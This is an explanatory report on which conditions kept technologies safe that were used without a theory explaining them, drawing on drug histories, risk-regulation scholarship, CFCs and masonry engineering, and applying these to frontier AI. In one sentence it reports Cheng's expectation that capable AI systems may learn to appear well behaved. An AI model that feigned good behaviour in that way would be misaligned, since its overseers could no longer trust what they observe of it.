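# Conditions under which technologies without an explanatory theory stayed safe

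## Technologies that worked before anyone could explain them

An atheoretical technology is one that people use although no accepted theory explains why it works or predicts when it will fail. Medicine has many, and engineering had many before physics could explain them. They have drawn new attention because the developers of frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the software and tools through which they act) also build things they cannot fully explain. Some researchers treat the older technologies as grounds for confidence about AI. How far that confidence is justified depends on what kept those technologies safe.

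### Modafinil and aspirin

Modafinil tablets treat excessive sleepiness caused by narcolepsy, sleep apnoea or shift work in adults. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 1998 under the name Provigil. Its manufacturer, Cephalon, states in the package insert, *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), that the mechanism by which it promotes wakefulness "is unknown". Researchers have not yet reconciled the evidence on the role of dopamine, a signalling chemical. Modafinil binds to the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears dopamine from the space around nerve cells, and does not keep mice awake if they lack this protein. Both findings suggest that the drug acts through dopamine. However, haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, cancels the wakefulness that amphetamine produces in rats but leaves the effect of modafinil intact.

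Cephalon can tell doctors a good deal about how to use the tablet. The recommended dose is 200 mg a day. Patients tolerate 400 mg well but get no consistent additional benefit from it, and patients with severe liver disease should take half the usual dose. Investigators gave 32 trial subjects between 1,000 and 1,600 mg a day and saw agitation and insomnia but nothing life-threatening, though there have been reports of fatal overdoses since the drug went on sale. Teva's prescribing information also lists three serious rashes among 933 children and adolescents in trials for attention deficit disorder, a use the FDA has not approved. Doctors learned all of this by giving people the drug and recording what happened.

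Aspirin has a much longer history of working without a correct explanation. In 1763 the English cleric Edward Stone reported to the Royal Society that powdered willow bark relieved fevers. *From plant extract to molecular panacea* (Wood, 2015) recounts that Stone had noticed the bark was as bitter as the Peruvian bark then used against malaria. He also reasoned that willows grow in wet ground and that remedies tend to be found near the causes of disease. He tried the powder on himself, starting with 20 grains (about 1.3 grams) and doubling the amount when he felt no ill effects, and then on about 50 other people over five years. The powder worked even though his theory was wrong. Chemists at the German company Bayer produced a stable form of acetylsalicylic acid in 1897, which the company sold as aspirin.

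In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain dates the explanation of how aspirin works to 1995, but pharmacologists usually credit John Vane, whose 1971 work won him a share of the 1982 Nobel Prize. The two dates refer to different discoveries. Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from forming prostaglandins, hormone-like substances involved in inflammation and pain, according to the Nobel Prize site's summary, *John R. Vane*. Aspirin does this by inhibiting cyclooxygenase (COX), the enzyme that carries out the first step in making them. That explained why a single drug acts on pain, fever and swelling, and why a whole family of related drugs does the same. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* describes how Philip Majerus and his collaborators followed the reaction at the molecular level in the mid-1970s, using aspirin with a radioactive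 label on its acetyl group.

The 1995 discovery that Zittrain probably has in mind concerned the enzyme's physical shape. In *The structural basis of aspirin activity inferred from the crystal structure*, Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995) used X-rays to picture the enzyme after a close chemical relative of aspirin had disabled it. The drug leaves its acetyl group on one amino acid, serine 530, where the group obstructs the channel to the enzyme's active site. Bayer had synthesized aspirin 74 years before Vane found out what it blocks, and 98 years before Loll and his colleagues found out how. The explanation may still be incomplete. Norris, in *A tree bark suspension and a Nobel Prize later*, mentions further effects of aspirin in the cell that are unrelated to the blocked channel, and the review *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* counts at least five pathways that the drug can affect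 and calls its mechanism "still unclear".

### What may be missing, and what a theory adds

In these histories, "nobody knows how it works" can mean several things. People may not know the mechanism, the parts and processes that produce the effect. They may lack a predictive law, a rule that gives the technology's behaviour from measurable conditions. Or they may not know which doses, loads, users or surroundings make a working technology harmful.

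People can know a technology's mechanism, a law that predicts its behavior, or the ways it fails without knowing the other two. Modafinil has no agreed mechanism, but pharmacologists have a useful law for its concentration in the blood: half is gone after about 15 hours, and in healthy volunteers taking 200 to 600 mg a day the concentration rises in proportion to the dose. They also have a partial list of failures from trials and case reports. After Vane's discovery, drug companies developed a group of painkillers whose mechanism they knew well, but they did not know when the drugs would fail. The COX enzyme comes in two forms. COX-1 is present in the stomach lining, where aspirin can cause bleeding, while COX-2 appears mainly in inflamed tissue. The companies therefore designed compounds that block only COX-2, expecting them to relieve pain without harming the stomach. The compounds increased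 the number of heart attacks and strokes. Wood's explanation is that the lining of blood vessels seems to use COX-2 to make a substance that prevents clots, while platelets use COX-1 to make one that promotes them, and the new drugs suppressed only the substance that prevents clots. Most of the drugs left the market.

No widely used technology has been free of accidents, so "safe" also needs a definition. To compare cases, this report counts a technology as safe if it caused harm at a rate that its users accepted and could reduce. Aspirin meets this standard even though it can cause bleeding. By the usual account (historians dispute who deserves the credit), Bayer's chemist Felix Hoffmann was looking for something gentler on his father's stomach than sodium salicylate, the arthritis drug of the day. He was reducing a known harm by trial and error, more than seventy years before Vane explained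 how aspirin works. But people cannot accept a harm they have not noticed, so a long history of use is weak evidence of safety if nobody looked for slow or hidden damage.

A theory's main advantage over trial and error is that it lets people predict outcomes outside past experience. A record of a drug's use covers only the doses and patients already tried, and a doctor who goes beyond it is guessing. A doctor who knows that aspirin permanently disables COX-1, and that platelets cannot make more of it, can work out that the effect on clotting will last as long as the platelet does, even after the drug has left the blood. A theory also identifies the conditions on which success depends, so people can watch for changes in them, and a failed prediction may reveal trouble before anyone is hurt. A record of success alone gives no such warning. Zittrain compares people who rely on one to a chicken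 that expects the farmer to keep bringing feed because he always has. The COX-2 drugs show that both benefits are limited by how complete the theory is, and that designers who trust an incomplete one may go further wrong than cautious tinkerers would.

### Intellectual debt

Zittrain calls the gap between use and explanation "intellectual debt". The term adapts "technical debt", which programmers use for hasty fixes that save time now but make a system harder to repair later. A society that adopts an answer without knowing why it is right benefits at once and postpones the explanation. He does not object to this in itself. Only a pedant, he writes, would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. He is concerned about machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by its builders. He thinks it will spread the drug industry's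 habit of finding answers before explanations to almost every field, and he gives three reasons to worry about that.

People who do not know how a system works cannot easily predict what it will do in unusual situations. Image classifiers of the late 2010s are an example. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph in ways invisible to the eye, and Google's classifier identified the picture as guacamole with complete confidence. They then painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the classifier identified it as a rifle from every angle. High accuracy on ordinary pictures had given no sign of either error. The students searched for these failures on purpose, which strengthens the example, because an adversary can also look directly for cases that past use does not cover.

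Zittrain also worries about interactions. With *n* drugs on the market there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to test, which is 4,950 pairs for a hundred drugs, and the number of possible combinations of any size grows exponentially. Nobody runs all those tests, so doctors discover many interactions in patients. Zittrain expects the same of AI systems that take in one another's output. His example is two Amazon booksellers who had automated their prices for an unremarkable book on fly genetics. Seller A charged 0.9983 times seller B's price, and seller B charged 1.27059 times seller A's. Each rule was sensible alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 each day, so it doubled roughly every three days. By the time a biologist noticed, the cheaper copy cost more than 1.7 million dollars. Neither program involved machine learning, and anyone could have read both rules, but nobody had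 examined how they would interact, and a theory of each part would not have revealed the problem.

He worries most that the debt may never be repaid. The companies that hold the data and models may be content with answers that work, while the academics who would want to supply the theory lack access to both. If public research money also moves towards whatever produces answers, fewer people will look for explanations. He proposes a public record, a kind of balance sheet, of where society relies on unexplained answers. He also suggests that companies place data sets and algorithms in escrow with universities once the public depends on them. This worry is harder to check than the other two because it is a forecast about institutions.

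### The argument from precedent

According to the argument from precedent, AI can be used safely without a theory of it because earlier technologies were. The historical premise is sound, at least for medicine. Since the late twentieth century, drug researchers have favoured target-based discovery, in which they pick a molecule in the body that they believe drives a disease and test compounds for their effect on it. In *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, Sadri (2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents from the past 150 years to trace the origin of every approved drug. Only 9.4 per cent of small-molecule drugs (a class that includes aspirin and modafinil) came from target-based tests.

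This figure measures how researchers found drugs, not how well anyone understands them now. It also depends on what one counts. Of the 113 first-in-class drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2013, 78 came from target-based approaches, but 33 of those were biologics (large molecules such as antibodies), which Sadri's percentage leaves out. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* is a better guide to how well drugs were understood when they were approved. In its tally, 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, or about one in twelve, had an unclear mechanism. This is legal because the FDA requires evidence of safety and efficacy but not a known mechanism, as *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* points out with the example of metformin, a common diabetes drug whose workings remain partly obscure.

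People have repeatedly used technologies before they understood them, and waiting would have meant going without their benefits. A rule that every drug needs a known mechanism, for example, would have kept aspirin from patients until 1971. Often the theory grew out of the use. *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*, a 2021 column in Quanta Magazine, notes that physicists worked out thermodynamics after a long period of tinkering with steam engines, and that people built ships for millennia before the equations of fluid motion were developed in the nineteenth century. The column builds on a response by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to Ali Rahimi, another AI researcher, who had likened the field to alchemy. LeCun replied that many sciences have gone through such a phase of trial and error and, in the column's paraphrase, that we have "nothing to fear" from it.

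*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues that throughout history people have usually used technologies first and understood them later, or never. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots.) Cheng writes that James Watt improved the steam engine before thermodynamics was developed, and that farming is ten thousand years old while molecular biology is only decades old.

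Engineers know the arithmetic that a frontier AI model performs and the procedure that trained it, but no accepted theory lets them predict from these what the finished model will be able to do or which inputs it will fail on. Cheng quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic who compare this to flying 747s with the Wright brothers' understanding of aviation.

Cheng believes that this ignorance is permanent. If human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, the hand-written kind of AI program that dominated the 1980s. Because expert systems proved much weaker than language models, he concludes that no such rules can exist. Cheng sets too high a standard for an explanation. Thermodynamics gives a limit on the efficiency of every heat engine without describing the path of any molecule, and a theory of AI that gave comparable limits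 would be valuable for safety even if it left most of a model's behaviour undescribed. The weakness of 1980s expert systems also shows only the limits of the rules people managed to write down at the time.

Cheng does not conclude that AI is safe. He expects training in good behaviour to become less reliable as models grow stronger, because a capable system can learn to appear well behaved. His history supports the claim that people can use what they do not understand, but the argument from precedent also requires that they can do so safely. Aspirin and modafinil show that this has happened, but they can show that it will happen again with AI only if AI shares whatever made it possible. Some technologies without an explanatory theory did serious harm, so something must have set the safe ones apart. The main candidates are six conditions: use within tested limits, stable and repeatable units,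 fast and visible feedback, reversibility, individually small failures, and objects that do not adapt to the rules applied to them.

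## Where the list of conditions comes from

The six conditions come from research that political scientists, lawyers and philosophers have done on risky technologies since the 1970s. They wanted to know how a society can use something whose dangers it cannot foresee. Their cases include both well-understood and poorly understood machines, but in all of them people had to act before they could work out where the harm would come from.

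### Obstacles to trial and error

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988, first published in 1986), Morone and Woodhouse asked why the United States had suffered no catastrophe from civilian technologies such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals, although critics had predicted several. Lowrance's review at the time, *And Grappling With Its Risks*, considered the book in light of the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl reactor fire and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Morone and Woodhouse began their research believing that American regulators had done a poor job, but changed their minds as they studied how the regulators worked.

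Morone and Woodhouse saw four possible explanations for the good safety record. The country might have been lucky, or the harm might not have appeared yet. Officials might have reacted to each danger without learning anything that would help with the next one. Or people might have found methods of averting disaster that would work again. Morone and Woodhouse explored this last possibility in five cases: toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research (which moves genes from one organism into another), damage to the ozone layer, and the greenhouse effect.

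The safety record was puzzling because people normally handle complicated problems by trial and error, which is difficult with these technologies. A single trial may expose very many people, sometimes the whole world. The effects may be irreversible, as when chemicals pollute groundwater that takes centuries to renew. Feedback may also come late. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. There may also be too many hazards to watch. American firms were selling more than 60,000 chemicals, and regulators lacked the information to decide which to examine first.

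Several of the conditions are these obstacles reversed. If each trial exposes only a few people, each failure stays small. If people can undo the effects, the technology meets the condition of reversibility, and if harm appears early, they get fast feedback. No condition is the direct opposite of having many hazards, but stable and repeatable units make the number easier to handle, because an inspector who has studied one item knows something about thousands of others.

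Later in the book, Morone and Woodhouse reduce the requirements for trial and error to two. The effects of errors must be bearably mild, and intelligible feedback must arrive reasonably soon. Their example of unintelligible feedback is a fall in crime after a police department changes its tactics. The new tactics may have worked, but the economy or the weather may have changed too. This is why the feedback condition requires feedback to be visible as well as fast.

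Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators had coped with the obstacles by combining five strategies: protecting against the worst outcomes, erring on the side of caution, testing for risks in advance, setting priorities among hazards, and learning from experience. Recombinant DNA research came closest to using all five. In the mid-1970s some scientists feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and start epidemics. The authorities prohibited the most dangerous experiments, graded the others by risk, and required stronger containment for the riskier ones. Researchers then simulated worst cases in controlled laboratories, concentrating on *E. coli* K-12, the strain that most experiments used. Because the results were reassuring, the authorities gradually relaxed the rules. The condition of use within tested limits describes this practice of extending a technology's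 use only as far as the evidence supports.

Nuclear engineers could not test their worst case so easily. A meltdown can follow many courses, so even several deliberate meltdowns would have left most of them unexplored. But engineers could test parts of the problem. In the early 1950s, when many feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable, experimenters let the water boil in small reactors and found that the reactors stayed stable. Manufacturers then began to design reactors in which the water boils.

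Five cases are a small sample, and regulators did not follow the whole system in any of them. No government had yet done anything beyond research on the greenhouse effect. The five strategies are therefore partly a description of what regulators did and partly advice on what they should do.

### The case for making mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had more confidence in trial and error. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979, he wrote to the magazine *American Scientist* to attack the demand that new technologies come with a guarantee against mistakes. He argued in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) that people learn only from errors, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected. Early models of any machine are unreliable, and their failures make later models safer. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived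 a rule against error.

Wildavsky developed the argument in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). In a passage that the policy researcher Adam Thierer quotes, Wildavsky argues that a rule that makes new things more expensive to try also does hidden harm, because it leaves in place existing hazards that a new technology might have reduced. Thierer says he is extending Wildavsky's framework to the risks of AI.

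Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, preventing harm before it happens, with resilience, the capacity to recover from harm and learn from it. According to an article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky for Econlib, an online economics library, anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it needs general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and communications, that people can apply to unexpected problems. In *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, a critical discussion of the book, Rothenberg (1993) notes that Wildavsky expected competitive markets to do this better than regulators.

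This is a strong argument for technologies whose failures people can survive and recognise, but Wildavsky saw its limits. In the 1979 letter he conceded that a society relying on resilience alone would overload its capacity to respond, and he wanted it to guard against the most likely or most dangerous harms. He also said he would limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the energy industry, since a country with several energy sources can cope when one fails. In the book, too, he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His defence of trial and error thus relies on failures being small enough to learn from.

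In a review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) divided the two approaches differently. He thought anticipation worked well for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and that a general capacity to respond might be better for unfamiliar ones, because nobody can foresee how they will go wrong. This advice is hardest to apply to an unfamiliar technology that could also fail catastrophically, since people can neither foresee the failure nor count on recovering from it.

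In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel looks for a way to introduce experimental technologies gradually. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits, and he treats its introduction as an experiment on society. He adapts the main codes of ethics for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, into sixteen conditions that make such an experiment acceptable.

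Half of these conditions concern learning and containment. Those who introduce a technology should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about its risks, such as laboratory tests. They should monitor its effects, and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. They should contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible and scale up deliberately, so that they can learn from early mistakes while these are still small. They should avoid locking society into the technology or weakening society's ability to recover from surprises. Any harm should be reversible, and where it is not, they should compensate the people who suffer it. The remaining conditions concern expected benefits, responsibility, consent and fairness.

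Van de Poel says that his framework is not a checklist and that weightier moral reasons can override any of its conditions. His list overlaps with Morone and Woodhouse's, but he draws on their book and on Wildavsky's, so the overlap does not independently confirm the list. He adds that people can have a lot of experience with one aspect of a technology and little with another. They have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, but that is a very short trial for waste that must stay in safe storage for up to 10,000 years.

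### Weak knowledge and strong control

The six conditions are not the whole explanation, because nuclear power has done far less harm than they would lead us to expect. Its failures can be very large, and some of their effects last for generations. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016), a professor of environmental law, offers a reason for the difference. He argues that managing a risk takes both knowledge of the danger and the capacity to control it, and that the two are often in tension, as the historian of science David Collingridge had pointed out. He sorts the experience of the previous forty years into six types of risk.

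He considers three types well managed on the whole:

- **New technologies with familiar dangers.** An engine may be new, but its exhaust consists of gases whose effects chemists already understand. Regulation usually comes late and then catches up.
- **Complex systems with precaution built in**, such as nuclear power, civil aviation and electrical grids.
- **Scientific research that might threaten humanity.** His examples are recombinant DNA, experiments to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth.

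The other three have caused more trouble:

- **Harm through a newly discovered mechanism.** Smog from car exhaust, acid rain and the disruption of hormones by industrial chemicals all belong here.
- **Risks that depend on how people respond to a technology.** When cars use less fuel, for example, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving.
- **Loosely defined technologies.** Nanotechnology and artificial intelligence are among the names that cover many different activities, so a rule aimed at the name may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

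Parson thinks nuclear power did well because strong control made up for weak knowledge. Severe accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so engineers cannot reliably calculate their risk or learn about them from routine operation. But a small number of technically competent organisations run the plants, engineers can add several independent layers of protection, and almost nobody opposes strict safety rules in principle. Parson counts no expected radiation deaths from Three Mile Island. For Chernobyl he gives about 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected from later cancers, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone from pollution by American coal-fired power stations.

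Parson warns that a low number of deaths is poor evidence of safety when the feared accident is rare, because it may not happen within a few decades. He is even more doubtful about the research cases. Scientists assessed the risks of recombinant DNA and of the colliders, went ahead, and nothing terrible followed, but he accepts that they may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky.

His account suggests that some technologies meet the conditions by nature, while others meet them only through continued work. An aspirin tablet is a small dose of a stable compound, and a patient who reacts badly can stop taking it. A reactor meets the condition of small failures only to the extent that engineers limit its failures with containment buildings and backup cooling, and it stops meeting the condition if they neglect that work. A technology may therefore have stayed safe because of the institutions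 around it.

Parson's analysis also supports two conditions that Morone and Woodhouse's obstacles barely cover. The first is that units are stable and repeatable. Parson observes that operators of complex systems come to understand the risks as they gain experience with stable or standardised designs, and that major innovations set this understanding back. The second concerns whether the thing being controlled adapts. Parson's example is drivers who respond to cheaper motoring, although in that case the users change, not the machine. Morone and Woodhouse give a more direct example in the insects that became resistant to farmers' sprays.

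### Survivors and failures

A list of conditions drawn from successful technologies may be wrong even if every success meets all of them. For example, all the safe technologies might have given fast feedback, but this would not explain their safety if the harmful ones gave equally fast feedback. People also tend to forget abandoned technologies, so the practices still in use make technologies without a theory look safer than they were.

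Morone and Woodhouse's record is also selective because it covers only civilian technologies in the United States. It leaves out the several thousand people who died at Bhopal, India, in 1984, although the American company Union Carbide owned the plant through its Indian subsidiary. Their verdict also depends on what one counts. They define a severe threat as one that could kill thousands of people a year, and they report that most careful estimates attribute 4 to 10 per cent of cancer deaths to air and water pollution and to chemicals at work and in consumer products. According to Econlib, cancer killed 182.5 of every 100,000 Americans in 1980, when the population was about 227 million. That comes to roughly 414,000 deaths, and 4 to 10 per cent of them is between 17,000 and 41,000 a year. Much of this toll came from workplace hazards such as asbestos, mining and welding, and the deaths were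 too scattered and slow to look like a catastrophe.

A fairer test compares cases where people corrected an error quickly with cases where they did not. Morone and Woodhouse's history of pesticides contains both kinds of case for the same product. American farmers began spraying arsenic compounds on their crops in the 1860s and 1870s. Beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists checked the complaint by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and orchardists, who needed bees for pollination, quickly complied.

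The same sprays were building up in the soil. Some early tests were worrying, but more reassuring ones got more publicity, and farmers could see that their harvests had improved. By the 1920s some orchard soils held up to 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. Farmers took about twenty years to deal with the harm to bees and about sixty to face the harm to soil. Dead bees were visible within a season and cost people money at once, whereas the soil damage was slow and hard to reverse. Ignorance cannot explain the longer delay over soil, because farmers knew equally little about both dangers at the start.

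Other technologies did harm while lacking different conditions, as the table shows.

| Technology | Harm | Condition it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenic sprays | Poisoned soil | Fast feedback; reversibility |
| DDT | Deaths of birds and fish | Fast feedback |
| Asbestos | Cancer | Fast feedback |
| Bloodletting | Weakened patients | Visible feedback, since the illness could hide the harm |
| Thalidomide | Birth defects | Use within tested limits, since pregnant women took it |
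| Early steam boilers | Deadly explosions | Individually small failures |
| Insecticides in general | Resistant pests | Objects that do not adapt |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | Loss of ozone | None, if one judges each appliance separately |

The table is weaker evidence than the comparison of bees with soil. Anyone who already knows that a technology failed can usually find some condition that it lacked. Late feedback also appears often partly because people correct errors that show up early, and historians pay little attention to those errors. Not every condition is strictly necessary, either. Nuclear power has done comparatively little harm even though its failures can be very large, because operators have compensated with strong control. The conditions are better understood as making safe use easier, and replacing a missing one takes effort. Chlorofluorocarbons show that a technology can meet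 all the conditions and still be unsafe.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s and in aerosol cans from the Second World War. They are not toxic and do not burn, which made them much safer than the alternatives, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. Chemists understood these properties well but had no account of where the gases went after they escaped.

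Chlorofluorocarbons met every condition when judged one refrigerator at a time. The appliance worked within limits its makers had tested, and each batch of the gas was the same as the next. Anyone watching for harm in the kitchen would have had quick feedback, and it was favourable. The owner could replace the machine, a leak released only a small amount, and the gas did not change its behaviour in response to rules.

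In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory of what happened next, which Morone and Woodhouse set out. Winds carry the gas up to the stratosphere, which can take ten years. Ultraviolet light there breaks it apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen, which absorbs less ultraviolet light, so more of that light reaches the ground. Each chlorine atom survives the reaction and can go on to destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland estimated that each 1 per cent loss of ozone would raise the rate of skin cancer by 2 per cent.

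Gas from individually safe appliances could build up to a dangerous total. If *N* appliances each release an amount *e* of gas a year, and the gas lasts *L* years on average, the atmosphere will eventually hold about *N* × *e* × *L*. For chlorofluorocarbons, *L* can be as much as a century, so the air would come to hold up to a hundred years' worth of emissions. A safety test on one refrigerator covers only *e*, not *N* or *L*, and a low *e* may even encourage more people to buy refrigerators.

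Several of the conditions failed for the atmosphere as a whole. There was only one unit, and everyone lived under it. Nobody could withdraw gas that had already escaped, so ozone would continue to disappear for many years after a complete ban. Feedback was also poor. Ozone levels vary by as much as 25 per cent from day to day, and most scientists doubted they could detect a human effect until about 5 per cent of the ozone had gone.

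Forecasts of ozone loss also kept changing. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council predicted an eventual loss of about 16.5 per cent if emissions continued at current rates. By 1983 its estimate had fallen to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the controversy seemed to be over. Then Harvard scientists calculated that losses would accelerate once the gases passed a certain concentration, which could bring the total back to about 15 per cent if use kept growing. Part of the disagreement was about future production of the gases, which atmospheric chemists could not know.

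The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Two years later the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a ceiling on the country's total production and an auction of production rights. Morone and Woodhouse call this a relatively novel idea, because regulators usually restrict the hazard of each activity and let people repeat it as often as they like, as with exhaust limits on cars. The agency never put the ceiling into effect. The magazine *Garden and Forest* had raised the same problem with arsenic in 1891, warning that hundreds of tons of poison in so many hands "in the aggregate must be a danger worthy of serious thought".

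Molina and Rowland worked out from chemistry that chlorofluorocarbons endangered the ozone layer, before anyone could have measured the effect. Forty years of experience with refrigerators had given no hint of the danger. More than a decade later, in 1985, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit production of the gases. Even in 1988, Katzman wrote that pessimists might think the question of chlorofluorocarbons was still undecided.

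## Use within tested limits

A technology's operating envelope is the range of uses, loads, doses and surroundings in which people have tried it. Inside the envelope, users can manage without a theory by interpolating, or judging a new case from tried cases on either side. If patients tolerate both 200 mg and 400 mg of modafinil, a doctor can expect them to tolerate 300 mg. Predicting their response to 4,000 mg would be extrapolation, which without a theory is only a guess. Chlorofluorocarbons also went outside their tested envelope, because manufacturers had decades of experience with them in kitchens but none in the stratosphere.

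Interpolation can fail too, because the response may jump between two tested cases or something that nobody recorded may have changed since the tests. In *Where do laws of nature come from?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a law of nature, in the sense of a dependable regularity, holds only while a "nomological machine" keeps running. This is a fixed enough arrangement of parts, with stable enough capacities, that behaves regularly when it operates repeatedly in a stable enough environment. The planetary system and an ordinary battery are both examples. The arrangement usually needs shielding as well. A battery gives a steady voltage as long as its casing keeps water out and it is kept away from fire.

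People can rely on a regularity they do not understand if they keep every feature of the arrangement the same, because they then need not know which features matter. The danger comes when they change a feature that seems irrelevant. For example, the medieval Devil's Bridge at Martorell in Spain has a small tower at the top of its arch. In *Galileo was Wrong*, the construction historian Santiago Huerta (2006) explains that the tower controlled who crossed, but that its weight also steadies the thin ring of stones underneath. Temporarily removing the tower during restoration could endanger the bridge.

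### Mapping an envelope by experiment

Engineers can also extend the tested range deliberately. Aircraft designers of the First World War needed to match propellers to engines and airframes, but had no theory reliable enough to do this by calculation. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) reports that William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 propellers in a small wind tunnel at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926. They designed the propellers in families whose members differed in blade twist or some other aspect of blade shape.

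The first stage covered 48 shapes. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the models as spread with some regularity over the whole field of propeller design. Each model was about three feet across. For each shape, the experimenters held the wind at roughly 30 or 40 miles per hour, ran the propeller at a series of speeds, and measured its thrust and the twisting force needed to turn it. Aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for many years, and could estimate from it how a propeller would perform if its shape fell between two of those tested.

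The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti made Durand and Lesley's propeller tests a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. Their method, parameter variation, gives designers numbers that they would otherwise have to get from a theory. Small models may still perform differently from full-sized propellers, so Durand and Lesley checked. In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, they fitted five full-sized propellers to an aeroplane and compared their performance in the air with wind-tunnel results for small models of the same form.

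Varying parameters can also show that a theory is incomplete. In the late 1940s Vincenti himself ran a supersonic wind tunnel at the Ames laboratory in California. A new theory by Allen Puckett predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part lay well forward. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) recalls how his team built one wing with its ridge 20 per cent of the way back and another with its ridge at 50 per cent. The wing with the forward ridge had more drag, which surprised the team. Puckett had left friction out of his calculation. The team coated the wings with a slowly drying liquid and found that air flowed smoothly over about three quarters of the wing with the ridge at the middle, but over only a quarter of the wing with the forward ridge. Turbulent air causes more friction, and the extra friction outweighed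 the reduction in drag Puckett had predicted.

Parameter variation is practical when a few variables describe the device. Testing every combination of three values for each of five variables requires 3⁵ = 243 models. With ten variables, it requires 59,049. The experimenter also has to know which variables to include.

### Arches and beams

Masons seem to have ignored tested limits. The arch is some 6,000 years old, but engineers did not apply a scientific theory of structures to it until the nineteenth century. Until then, builders used rules of proportion. One late Gothic manual set the thickness of a church choir's wall at a tenth of the vault's span, and the depth of its buttresses at three tenths. Masons applied such fractions to buildings of any size, so a master who had vaulted 10 metres and went on to vault 20 was extrapolating. Even so, many of the largest buildings have stood for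 centuries.

In 1966 the engineer Jacques Heyman explained why, and Huerta sets out his reasoning. The stones of an arch push against one another, and the push travels down to the supports along a path called the line of thrust. Robert Hooke had found in 1675 that this line has the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down. Heyman assumed that the stones never crush or slide and that the joints cannot resist being pulled apart. On these assumptions, an arch will stand if at least one line of thrust fits inside the masonry.

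A masonry arch can stand if the line of thrust lies within its stones, which depends only on the arch's shape. If a builder multiplies every dimension by *k*, each stone becomes *k*³ times as heavy, but all the forces grow by the same factor, so their directions do not change and the line of thrust keeps its place within the stones. A semicircular arch needs a thickness of about 1/18 of its span at any size, and builders usually doubled this for safety. For the same reason, a small model can show whether a full-size arch will stand. Huerta's *Block models of the masonry arch and vault* partly attributes the progress of masonry between Roman times and the Renaissance to the ease of scaling up from small models.

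Size does matter to the stone itself. The weight grows as *k*³ and the area that carries it as *k*², so the stress grows as *k*. At some size the stone will crush, and Heyman's first assumption will be false. For a semicircular arch of twice the minimum thickness, Huerta gives the greatest span as

*s* = 2σ / πγ

where σ is the highest stress the engineer will allow and γ is the weight of the stone per unit of volume. The thickness does not appear, because a thicker arch is heavier but also has more area to carry the weight. Medium sandstone weighs 20 kilonewtons per cubic metre. If the engineer allows a fifth of its crushing strength, the limit is about 128 metres, and at the full crushing strength it is about 640. The dome of the Pantheon in Rome spans 43 metres. The main piers of St Peter's carry an average stress of 1.7 newtons per square millimetre, where this sandstone would crush at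 20.

Masons were thus approaching a limit that they could not calculate, but almost nothing they wanted to build would have reached it. An engineer who considered only the strength of the stone could have designed a less safe arch than the masons did. An arch spanning 18 metres must be at least one metre thick, and Huerta calculates that stress alone would require another 8 centimetres. An arch of that thickness would have low stresses but be on the verge of collapse. The masons' rule gives a thickness of two metres.

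The same kind of rule fails for beams. In 1638 Galileo considered how size affects a beam fixed in a wall at one end. When every dimension is multiplied by *k*, the beam's bending strength grows as *k*³, because it depends on cross-sectional area times depth. Its weight also grows as *k*³, but acts at a distance from the wall that grows as *k*, so the bending effect grows as *k*⁴. The beam therefore becomes weaker relative to its load in proportion to its size. If a beam's own weight uses a tenth of its strength, a beam ten times as large in every dimension will break.

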